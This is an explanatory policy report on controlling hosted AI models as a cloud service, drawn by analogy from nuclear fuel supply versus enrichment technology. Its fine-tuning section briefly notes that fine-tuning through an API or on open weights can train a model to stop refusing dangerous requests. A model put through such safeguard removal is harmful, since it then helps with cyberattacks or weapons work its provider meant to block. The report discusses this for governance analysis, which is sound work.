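# Governing AI Supplied as a Cloud Service While the Model Weights and Training Know-How Stay with the Provider

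## What does a customer receive when using an AI model through the cloud?

A hosted model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that customers use over the internet while it stays on computers its provider controls. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini use them this way. The customer pays for the model's answers, while the provider keeps the model and the knowledge of how to make another one.

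Governments have an interest in cloud services that keep model weights with the provider because the most capable models can help with cyberattacks or weapons design as well as ordinary work, and because nobody can recall a copy of a model once it has spread. Nuclear policy has dealt with a comparable problem for decades. A state that wants nuclear power can buy enriched uranium as reactor fuel, but the countries that know how to enrich uranium guard the technology because it can also produce material for bombs. Whether governments can treat AI similarly depends partly on what crosses the border when a foreign customer uses a hosted model.

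### What a model consists of

A model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Its developer first designs the arrangement of those operations and writes it as code, but the outputs are meaningless until the model is trained. The developer trains it by running large quantities of data through it while an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the outputs.

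The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the weights matter most. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. It is not in force today, but its technical reasoning still holds. Developers often publish their designs and supporting code, and an outsider may be able to reverse-engineer the rest more easily than train new weights. The code is useless without the weights, but anyone who has both, and enough computers, can run the model.

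Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output. Training know-how is a separate asset, made up of the methods, data recipes, code and practical experience that a team needs to produce such a model. The weights are the result of that know-how but do not contain a description of it.

### The path of a request

Suppose a foreign company wants its software to answer questions about the weather. Its programmers use the provider's API (application programming interface), through which the software sends requests to a hosted model and receives answers. A sample request in OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* contains a secret key that identifies the account, the name of a model, a question about today's weather in Boston, and a description of a function that the customer's software can perform, in this case looking up the current weather for a given place.

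The request travels to a data centre, where the provider's servers check the key. The provider therefore knows which account sent the request and can refuse to serve it. Many providers next run the text through a filter that detects and blocks harmful content. If the request passes, chips that hold the weights carry out the inference, producing the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and calculating each token from all the text so far. Some models first generate long intermediate working, called a "chain of thought". This takes more computing power but lets them solve harder problems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A second filter may check the output before the provider sends it back.

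The customer receives either text or an action. In the weather example, the action is a short structured instruction that names the lookup function and fills in a city and a temperature unit. The customer's software, not the provider, looks up the weather and can send the result back in a further request. An AI agent is a model that works through many such rounds towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser. A hosted model can therefore affect machines anywhere in the world while staying on the provider's servers.

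The provider keeps the weights, the code that runs them, the training data and the training know-how. It also keeps a record of the exchange. By default, for example, OpenAI's main interface stores the model's responses for 30 days. In this sense the customer reveals more than the provider does. Some organisations prefer to run models on their own machines to keep sensitive data off other people's servers.

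### The cost of training and the cost of running

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pre-training, the largest stage, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training needs less computing power but a great deal of skilled labour. Staff train the model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and alternate this training with tests until the model performs as they want. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from greater size, which makes know-how more valuable. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed proprietary algorithmic advances among the reasons why developers of closed models got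 more capability out of the same computing resources.

Someone who already has the weights skips all of this. For example, in July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. According to IBM, Inkling has 975 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) but uses only 41 billion of them at a time. At two bytes per parameter, the full model takes up just under two terabytes, which fits on an external hard disk.

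Engineers commonly estimate that generating one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, or about 82 billion operations for Inkling. The Bureau's 2025 rule set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10²⁶ training operations. A training run at that threshold uses as much computation as generating roughly 1.2 quadrillion tokens with Inkling.

Training a leading model also takes much more skill than running a downloaded one, since competent systems engineers can do the latter but training requires a research organisation. Running a model still requires specialised hardware. A two-terabyte model needs at least one server of specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and a service for millions of people needs data centres. A government that obtained the weights but had few chips could use the model only on a small scale.

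### Four things a foreign customer might obtain

An AI supplier might provide a customer abroad with answers from a hosted model, compute rental, a copy of the weights, or training know-how. Compute rental means hiring remote chips to run one's own software, which may include training one's own model. The table compares these four from the supplier's point of view and assumes that no one else has published the weights.

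| | Answers from a hosted model | Rented chips | A copy of the weights | Training know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer copy it? | The answers, yes; the model, no | No | Yes, perfectly and at once | Yes, but slowly, through documents, code and experienced people |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Yes, for future requests | Yes, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded | No | No |
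| Can the supplier observe its use? | Yes, prompts and answers both pass through its machines | Partly: the account, the number of chips and the hours, but often not the work itself | No | No |
| Can the customer modify it? | Only in ways the provider allows | The software, freely; the chips, no | Yes, including removal of safeguards | Yes |
| Can the customer make a successor with it? | To a degree, by training another model on the answers | Yes, with know-how, data and enough chips | To a degree, by training the copy further | Yes, with data and enough chips |

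The biggest difference between using a hosted model and holding its weights is that the provider can withdraw a hosted model, and providers routinely do. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3, both leading models in 2025, for December 11, 2026. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but sometimes only two weeks for previews, and reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. A website can take down published weights, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can continue to use and share it. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried about a single leak because a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might have permanent use of all its capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but doubts that AI data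 centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

Rented chips are harder to place. The supplier can cut them off at any time, which makes them look like answers from a hosted model. However, what a customer takes away from a long rental may be a finished set of weights, and cutting off the account afterwards does not undo that. As the Washington think tank CNAS pointed out in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), US export controls at the time restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips through a cloud provider. (How the law treats each column is a question for later.)

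A supplier can't regain control of weights or know-how once they leak, but a copy of the weights captures only the model as it was when copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests, so a stolen model could lose much of its advantage fairly quickly. It would still be able to do whatever dangerous things it could do on the day of the theft. A team with know-how and chips can keep producing new models, so losing know-how seems worse if the worry is a rival state's long-term capability. If the worry is a single attack by a small group, losing the weights is probably worse, because the group can use them without being able to train a model.

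The bottom row shows why supplying only answers does not fully protect a model's abilities. In distillation, one model is trained on another's outputs to acquire some of its abilities. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other developers' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in Inkling's final training phase. The weights of those models were public, so this did not involve getting around a restriction, but answers from a hosted model are the same kind of training material.

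Hosting a model also withholds nothing from customers who can get it elsewhere. An OECD article, *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, distinguishes the developers that train a model from the providers that sell access to it through an API. One open-weight model may have several providers, so a customer turned away by one can go to another or download the weights. The first column of the table therefore describes a model whose weights only the developer and its chosen partners hold.

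### Fine-tuning through an API

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. A customer who has the weights can do this without asking anyone. Some providers also offer fine-tuning through an API, which lets the customer change how the model behaves without receiving the weights.

In OpenAI's version, the customer uploads a file of sample prompts with the responses it wants. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and has seen improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI's machines then update the weights. One sample job in the guide makes ten passes over its training file in about fifteen minutes. The customer receives a name for the new model, a string of characters to put in future requests. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes much the same procedure. The customer chooses a base model, a dataset and the region where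 the job runs, and receives an address for requests.

Providers can fine-tune a model for each customer cheaply because they don't have to store a whole new model each time. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation for its hosted fine-tuning. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves an original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a correction to W. The tuned model then computes with W + BA. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, the correction needs 320,000 numbers, about a third of one percent as many. The provider holds both W and the small file containing the customer's changes, which is of little use without W.

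OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a more open-ended method, in which the customer supplies a program that scores answers (a grader) instead of correct examples. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the method reinforces successful answers, it sharpens abilities the model already has but doesn't help with tasks at which the model never succeeds.

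On most rows of the table, API fine-tuning is still a hosted service. The provider can see the training data and later requests, the customer cannot copy the tuned model, and that model becomes unavailable when OpenAI retires the base model. The exception is modification, because training that can teach a model a company's house style could also teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Users of open-weight models already remove safeguards this way. OpenAI automatically screens training data for reinforcement fine-tuning before a job can run, citing product safety, and it can do so only because customers must send it the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists API fine-tuning as a separate level of access, above plain API use and below published weights, but still counts it as closed. This seems right about who holds the weights, but it understates how much control over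 the model's behaviour has moved to the customer.

It is unclear how long this option will last. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines, by contrast, offers Tinker. Customers write the training procedure themselves and the company runs it on its own machines, as VentureBeat reported in *Thinking Machines' first official product is here*. This is close to renting compute, but Tinker works on open-weight models, so the starting weights were already public.

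### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gave a name to the idea of letting people use a model without possessing it. At the time, AI developers mostly saw a choice between publishing a model for anyone to download and keeping it to themselves. Shevlane proposed a third option, "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a system that the developer keeps. A developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the model itself as information they can keep and take apart.

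Governing AI supplied through the cloud requires two kinds of control. Controls on use set who may do what with the system, through rules, monitoring, quotas and the power to revoke an account. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those rules by altering the system or reconstructing it. The first kind depends on the second, because a rule is hard to enforce against someone with a private copy. Keeping the weights makes supervision possible but does not ensure it, since a company can lock up its weights and still sell answers to anyone who pays, for any purpose.

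An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API. Shevlane explained in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that researchers and companies could use GPT-3 while OpenAI kept every copy, banned uses such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off those who broke the rules. Shevlane's main argument was that a developer that still holds every copy can narrow or end access when harm appears. This matters because people often learn what harm a technology does only after it has spread too far to call back, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The argument holds as long as the developer notices the harm in time and no comparable model is available elsewhere.

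An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power. OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 were acceptable, and outside researchers could study only as much of the model as the company exposed. Shevlane acknowledged the problem and suggested that developers could give researchers deeper access, that a neutral third party could take over decisions about permitted uses, and that governments could eventually regulate them. None of these remedies fully solves the problem for a customer abroad, because the third party or the government might also be foreign.

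## How does nuclear nonproliferation separate fuel services from enrichment technology?

A few companies enrich uranium for most countries with nuclear power stations. The rules for this trade are based on the physics of enrichment, in particular how little a plant that makes reactor fuel differs from one that makes bomb material.

### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, or forms of the element with different weights. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

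The isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by a weight difference of about 1%. All commercial plants now do this with gas centrifuges. A tall, thin rotor spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more, which drives the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them and pass the gas from each to the next.

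The industry measures this sorting in separative work units (SWU). The US Energy Information Administration defines the unit in the EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

and x is the share of uranium-235 in each stream. The function V measures how well sorted a kilogram of uranium is. It equals zero for an even mixture and rises as either isotope comes to dominate.

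Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% uranium-235 from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% in the waste. Since no uranium-235 disappears, it needs 11.75 kilograms of feed and produces 10.75 kilograms of waste. The values of V are about 2.65 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.89 for the feed, so the separative work is 7.29 SWU. One kilogram at 93% takes 232 kilograms of feed and 202 SWU.

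### How a utility buys enrichment

A utility that needs fuel usually buys uranium from a mining company, has another company convert it to uranium hexafluoride, and sends that to an enricher. Under one contract, the American enricher USEC credited the customer's uranium to a "Feed Account", much as a bank records a deposit. The utility pays the enricher for the enrichment work, measured in separative work units (SWU). The enricher then sends the enriched uranium to a fuel fabricator, which presses it into pellets and loads them into fuel rods.

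According to the EIA, American utilities bought 13 million separative work units (SWU) of uranium enrichment from four sellers in 2025, at an average price of $108.70 per SWU, and 77% of that enrichment took place abroad. A large reactor uses about 146,000 SWU a year, which would cost its owner roughly $16 million at that price.

The enricher doesn't have to explain its centrifuges in this transaction. The customer can measure the uranium it gets back but can't work out from it how to build a centrifuge. A customer can even own part of a plant without getting access to the technology. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes Eurodif, a French plant with French, Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian owners. France operated it, and the other owners were entitled to a share of the product but never got access to the technology.

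### Why the plant is the sensitive item

A centrifuge plant that fuels one 1,000-megawatt reactor could instead produce material for about 15 gun-type or 30 implosion bombs a year, according to the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. The reactor needs about 20,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5% each year, which takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb needs around 50 kilograms enriched to 93%, which takes about 10,000 separative work units (SWU), and a more efficient implosion bomb needs about half that. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) similarly puts the number of bombs at "dozens".

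Most of the work of enrichment lies in removing the first large mass of uranium-238, and by the time uranium reaches 5% there is much less material left to sort. Holdren calculated that 5% fuel already contains 71% of the work needed to reach 93%. If the owner of the plant above had a year's worth of reactor fuel in store and fed it back through the centrifuges, it could in theory have about 1,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in just under five months, enough for about 40 implosion bombs.

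Enriching uranium to the 5% used in reactor fuel takes 71% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, but a country without an enrichment plant can't do the other 29%. Its fresh fuel stays at 5%, which is too low for a bomb, although used fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in one. A country with a plant can make its own fuel and then continue enriching it to weapons grade. Suppliers therefore sell fuel fairly readily but guard enrichment technology.

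Centrifuges are also hard to police once a country has them. Wood and colleagues estimated that operators could switch a fuel plant to weapons-grade production within days, possibly before other governments could agree on a response. A secret plant would be hard to find because a centrifuge hall uses about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a food services building, while the older gaseous-diffusion plants used about 10,000. Inspections alone therefore give weak protection, which is the main argument for withholding the technology.

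### The treaty and the suppliers' guidelines

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, does not mention enrichment plants by name. Article III requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all its peaceful nuclear material. It also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards.

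Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, consistent with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. It also commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. Governments have long disagreed about what this means for enrichment. Iran and others read it as protecting their right to build enrichment plants under inspection. Supplier countries answer that a right to develop a technology does not oblige any particular supplier to sell it.

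Supplier governments filled the gap with their own guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 member governments in 2016, agreed on its first guidelines in 1977 and published them in 1978, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. For decades the rule on enrichment was vague. Paragraph 6 of the version that the IAEA (2003) circulated advised suppliers to "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities and technology, but didn't define who qualified to receive them.

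In 2011 the group replaced this with specific criteria, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). Under the revised paragraph 6, suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient, at a minimum,

- belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it;
- has no serious breach of its safeguards agreement before the IAEA's board;
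- follows the group's guidelines and runs effective export controls of its own;
- has signed an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, guarantees permanent safeguards and covers any retransfer;
- has committed to agreed standards of physical protection; and
- has committed to international safety standards.

The recipient should also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access, or a regional equivalent. Suppliers should encourage the recipient to accept a multinational plant instead of a national one.

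Suppliers should still set limits on a country that passes all these tests. Under paragraph 7, they should seek a binding promise that it will not enrich uranium above 20%, and should design the plant to make exceeding that level as difficult as possible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. For any enrichment method that companies had proved on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should as far as practicable keep back "enabling design and manufacturing technology". They should also supply the plant "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication", an arrangement known as black-box supply.

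The guidelines treat fuel very differently from enrichment technology. Under paragraph 12, suppliers should facilitate access to nuclear material for peaceful uses and encourage customers to take full advantage of the international market in fuel services. But under paragraph 4, a state without nuclear weapons should ordinarily receive nuclear items such as fuel only if it accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including material it got elsewhere.

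The guidelines are not a treaty, and almost every sentence in them uses "should". They take effect only through each member's national law.

### American rules on help and advice

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material, including fuel, while the Department of Energy controls technology and assistance under a regulation known as Part 810. The statute behind Part 810, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2011), makes it unlawful to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233 and any uranium enriched above its natural level.

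The Department of Energy's Part 810 rule is broad because it defines assistance to include instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services. An American engineer who talks a foreign team through a problem with its centrifuges has provided assistance, even without sending any drawings or parts. The rule also applies inside the United States. A company needs authorisation to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, unless that employee is a permanent resident or has protected status such as asylum.

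Part 810 gives American companies general permission to export ordinary reactor technology to 51 destinations without advance approval, although they must report what they do (Department of Energy, 2026). According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, enrichment technology needs specific approval for every destination, including countries such as France that can receive commercial reactor designs under the general permission.

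When officials consider such a request, they look at the country's nonproliferation record and safeguards, how much the technology would add to what the country can already do, and whether it could get something comparable from another supplier.

Published information is exempt, so a company may run a seminar for foreign customers using public documents. But if its experts add unpublished analysis of those documents, that analysis may need authorisation. The Department therefore treats an expert's explanation separately from the facts it explains, and sometimes as more sensitive.

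### What suppliers offer in place of the technology

Buying enrichment is often cheaper than building a plant, but the savings alone give a country little reason to forgo its own plant. Wood and colleagues calculated that a national plant that enriched uranium at triple the market price would raise the final cost of nuclear power by less than 10%. A government might reasonably accept that cost to protect itself against a supplier cutting it off. Suppliers who want a country to forgo enrichment therefore have to convince it that the fuel will keep coming.

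Utilities ordinarily buy enrichment under long-term contracts. In 2015, these covered about 11.9 million of the 12.9 million separative work units (SWU) bought by American utilities, according to the EIA's *2015 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2016). Such contracts protect a utility against market swings, but they offer little protection if the supplier's government stops exports.

Under a fuel lease, the supplier also takes the fuel back after use. Used fuel contains plutonium, which a country with a reprocessing plant could separate for weapons. Taking the fuel back prevents this and relieves the customer of the waste. Russia supplies fuel to Iran's Bushehr reactor and removes it after use, as Holdren mentions in his account of Iran's programme. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, sells similar packages elsewhere that combine construction, fuel and removal of spent fuel.

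The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Back-End Concepts* outlines a multilateral scheme in which an international entity would lease fuel to a user country, and a broker would arrange the delivery of fresh fuel and the later transfer of used fuel to a regional storage site. American utilities already lease fuel for financial reasons, and in some leases the rent depends on how much heat the fuel produces. The multilateral scheme would need a lot of start-up money and many agreements between governments, and the countries it was meant for might commit to other suppliers before everyone had signed.

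The law also limits how firm any American promise can be. The Academy points out that a later act of Congress or executive order would override a US supply commitment, even if the customer had followed every nonproliferation rule. The promise's reliability therefore depends on American politics over the life of a reactor, which can be 60 years or more.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan tries to remove the dependence on any one government. The agency's board approved it in December 2010, and donors including the United States, the European Union and Kuwait gave $150 million, enough for about 20 years, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. It holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. According to the IAEA, that could power a large city for three years. A country can draw on it only if five conditions hold, which the IAEA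 sets out as follows:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant;
- the country can't get the uranium from the market, from another state or by any other means;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material;
- the IAEA's board has no safeguards issue concerning the country under consideration; and
- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium it receives.

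The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. It does not have to give up enrichment, and the IAEA specifies that the bank does not affect member states' right to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities.

The bank holds only enough uranium to supply one large reactor for about three years, and the world has several hundred reactors. It also stores uranium hexafluoride, not finished fuel, so a country that drew on it would still need a company to turn the material into fuel assemblies that fit its reactor. Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*, consider sole dependence on Russian or Chinese assemblies the greatest long-term vulnerability for countries that plan to buy Russian or Chinese reactors.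 When The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no country had yet asked for the bank's uranium, according to the plant's operator.

### Keeping track of the fuel after delivery

Fuel remains under safeguards after it leaves the supplier. The method is essentially bookkeeping backed by inspection. The operator of each site records all nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the government passes these records to the IAEA. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory and inspectors check it. They then compare what is there with what ought to be there:

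material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Accounting for fuel at a reactor is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers. If a site starts the year with 200 assemblies, receives 60 and ships out 50, inspectors should find 210. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved an assembly.

An enrichment plant is harder to check than a reactor because it handles uranium as a gas, and no measurement of a gas is exact. A commercial plant that serves 30 large reactors produces around 600,000 kilograms of 5% uranium a year, which contains 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235. A measurement error of 0.2% would amount to 60 kilograms of uranium-235, more than two implosion bombs contain. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty with frequent checks and continuous monitoring, but they have much less room for error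 than at a reactor.

Wood and colleagues describe the purpose of safeguards as deterrence through timely detection, so that other countries can step in before there is a bomb. Safeguards do not physically stop a government from taking material. They depend on uranium being a physical substance that can't be in two places at once. Know-how can't be safeguarded this way, since inspectors can't take an inventory of what a country's engineers have learned.

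### Two ways to map the distinction onto AI

The most direct way to apply this to AI is to treat a hosted model's answers as the fuel and its weights as the enrichment plant. Training know-how then corresponds to the ability to build plants, and renting chips corresponds to renting time at someone else's plant. A competing analogy treats the weights as the fissile material and the chips that produced them as the centrifuges. A hosted model is then like a reactor that stays in the supplier's country and exports only electricity.

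| AI | Weights as the plant | Weights as fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted model | Reactor fuel | Electricity from a reactor in the supplier's country |
| Model weights | Enrichment plant | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Training know-how | Ability to build enrichment plants | Ability to build and run enrichment plants |
| Rented chips | Hired time at a plant | Hired time at a plant |

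The first mapping captures the commercial relationship, in which the customer keeps buying a product but never receives the technology that makes it. It also captures dual use, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the same weights can help a user fix a security flaw or exploit it. Whoever holds the centrifuges or weights decides how they are used, so a government that accepts this mapping would let companies sell answers widely while restricting weights and know-how.

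The rival mapping better explains how weights are made and why people might steal them. Training is a long and expensive industrial process, and the weights store the result, much as enriched uranium stores separative work. The 71% figure has a rough counterpart here, because most of the effort in an open-weight model is already complete when a user downloads it, and removing its safeguards takes comparatively little more. This mapping draws attention to security at AI companies and to who controls the chips.

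Renting chips fits the nuclear analogy better if model weights are compared to fissile material rather than to the enrichment plant. A utility that pays for time at an enrichment plant takes home enriched uranium, and a company that rents chips to train a model takes home weights. If weights are compared to the plant, the customer has rented time at a plant and left with a plant of its own, which no enrichment contract allows. A government that compares weights to the plant could easily underrate compute rental, because enrichment contracts include nothing like it.

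The first mapping seems more useful for deciding what to sell to customers abroad, because it distinguishes a product from the means of making it. But its weakest point is the comparison between fuel and a model's answers. A reactor uses up its fuel, and a customer without an enrichment plant can't enrich it further. A model's customer can save its answers, copy them for free and use them to train another model. Some answers might also be dangerous without any further processing.

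Neither mapping deals well with copying. If someone steals 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a careful inventory will show the loss. Copying a set of weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector could account for every authorised copy and still not know whether another existed.

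## Did the nuclear separation work, and who has applied it to AI?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 31 had operating nuclear power programmes in 2017. Thirty-one countries, not all the same ones, had some ability to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel at some point between 1939 and 2012. Nuclear power has spread much further than nuclear weapons, but that doesn't prove that withholding technology was the reason. Many countries never wanted nuclear weapons, some relied on an ally that had them, and suppliers chose whom to help. Several political scientists have tried to separate these causes.

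### Countries that received sensitive help

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examines whether countries that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Assistance counted as sensitive if a government helped another to design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Kroenig left out fuel-cycle services, uranium mining and help with reactors. This is almost the same distinction that suppliers make between fuel and enrichment technology.

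Twelve countries first received such help between 1958 and 1997. China, Israel and Pakistan had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Japan, Brazil and Taiwan are among the recipients that never built one.

These counts ignore other differences between countries, so Kroenig fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The hazard is the rate at which countries without nuclear weapons acquire them at a given time. The model assumes

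h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline rate, each x is a characteristic of the country, such as having received sensitive help, and each β measures the effect of that characteristic. For sensitive help, β came out at 2.09. Since exp(2.09) is about 8.1, a country that had received help acquired weapons at about eight times the rate of an otherwise similar country. The model took account of income, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, form of government and trade. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the ratio was about 4.4.

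The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 28 times, and the effect loses statistical significance if any two of China, Israel and Pakistan are removed. The governments most determined to get a bomb may also have worked hardest to find a supplier, in which case their determination explains part of the effect. Kroenig partly addressed this by matching recipients with countries that resembled them in wealth, rivalries and other measurable ways. He found an even larger effect, though matching can't account for how badly each country's leaders wanted a bomb.

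The case histories make the effect more plausible. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Starting in the 1960s, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help. Both refused, and Egypt never built a weapon.

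### Does ordinary civilian help spread weapons too?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, disputed the view that only sensitive nuclear help is dangerous and that suppliers can offer the rest freely. The study covered more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found the effect even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

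The United States supplied Iran's Tehran research reactor in the 1960s. According to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran irradiated fuel pellets there from 1988 to 1992 for secret experiments in separating plutonium.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear power. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.25% for a country without one. If reactors under construction also count, the comparison reverses, with 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for those without. However, the 0.17% is based on a single weapons programme, Argentina's, and the 0.51% on about four.

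After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller found that countries with a reactor working or under construction had about 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Countries that pursued weapons succeeded about equally often with a nuclear power programme (four of nine) and without one (three of eight). Miller acknowledges that tests on so few cases have limited statistical power, so they can't rule out a moderate effect.

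The two studies conflict partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a reactor, so Miller treats them as having no nuclear power programme. Miller also leaves out research reactors, and a government that wants a bomb may gain more from trained scientists and a small reactor than from a commercial power station under inspection.

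Some disagreement remains, though. In a separate check, Kroenig found that countries that had received foreign help building reactors, including research reactors, were if anything less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig suggested that the bargain in the NPT might be working, with some countries giving up the bomb in exchange for civilian help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues later debated Fuhrmann's findings directly in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

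Miller suggests that power programmes might hold countries back because they involve foreign purchases, visible sites and inspections, which make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. They also give a government something to lose, since a country that buys its reactor fuel from foreign suppliers risks its electricity supply if it pursues a bomb. Miller counted only 12 countries that made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the 1970s the United States opposed planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and each time it at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or tightening the safeguards.

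None of these studies isolates the effect of selling fuel. They give decent evidence that handing over enrichment or reprocessing technology is dangerous, and much weaker evidence that fuel sales persuade countries to do without it. The case for fuel sales rests mainly on Miller's explanation and the history of particular countries.

### Stolen designs and home-built centrifuges

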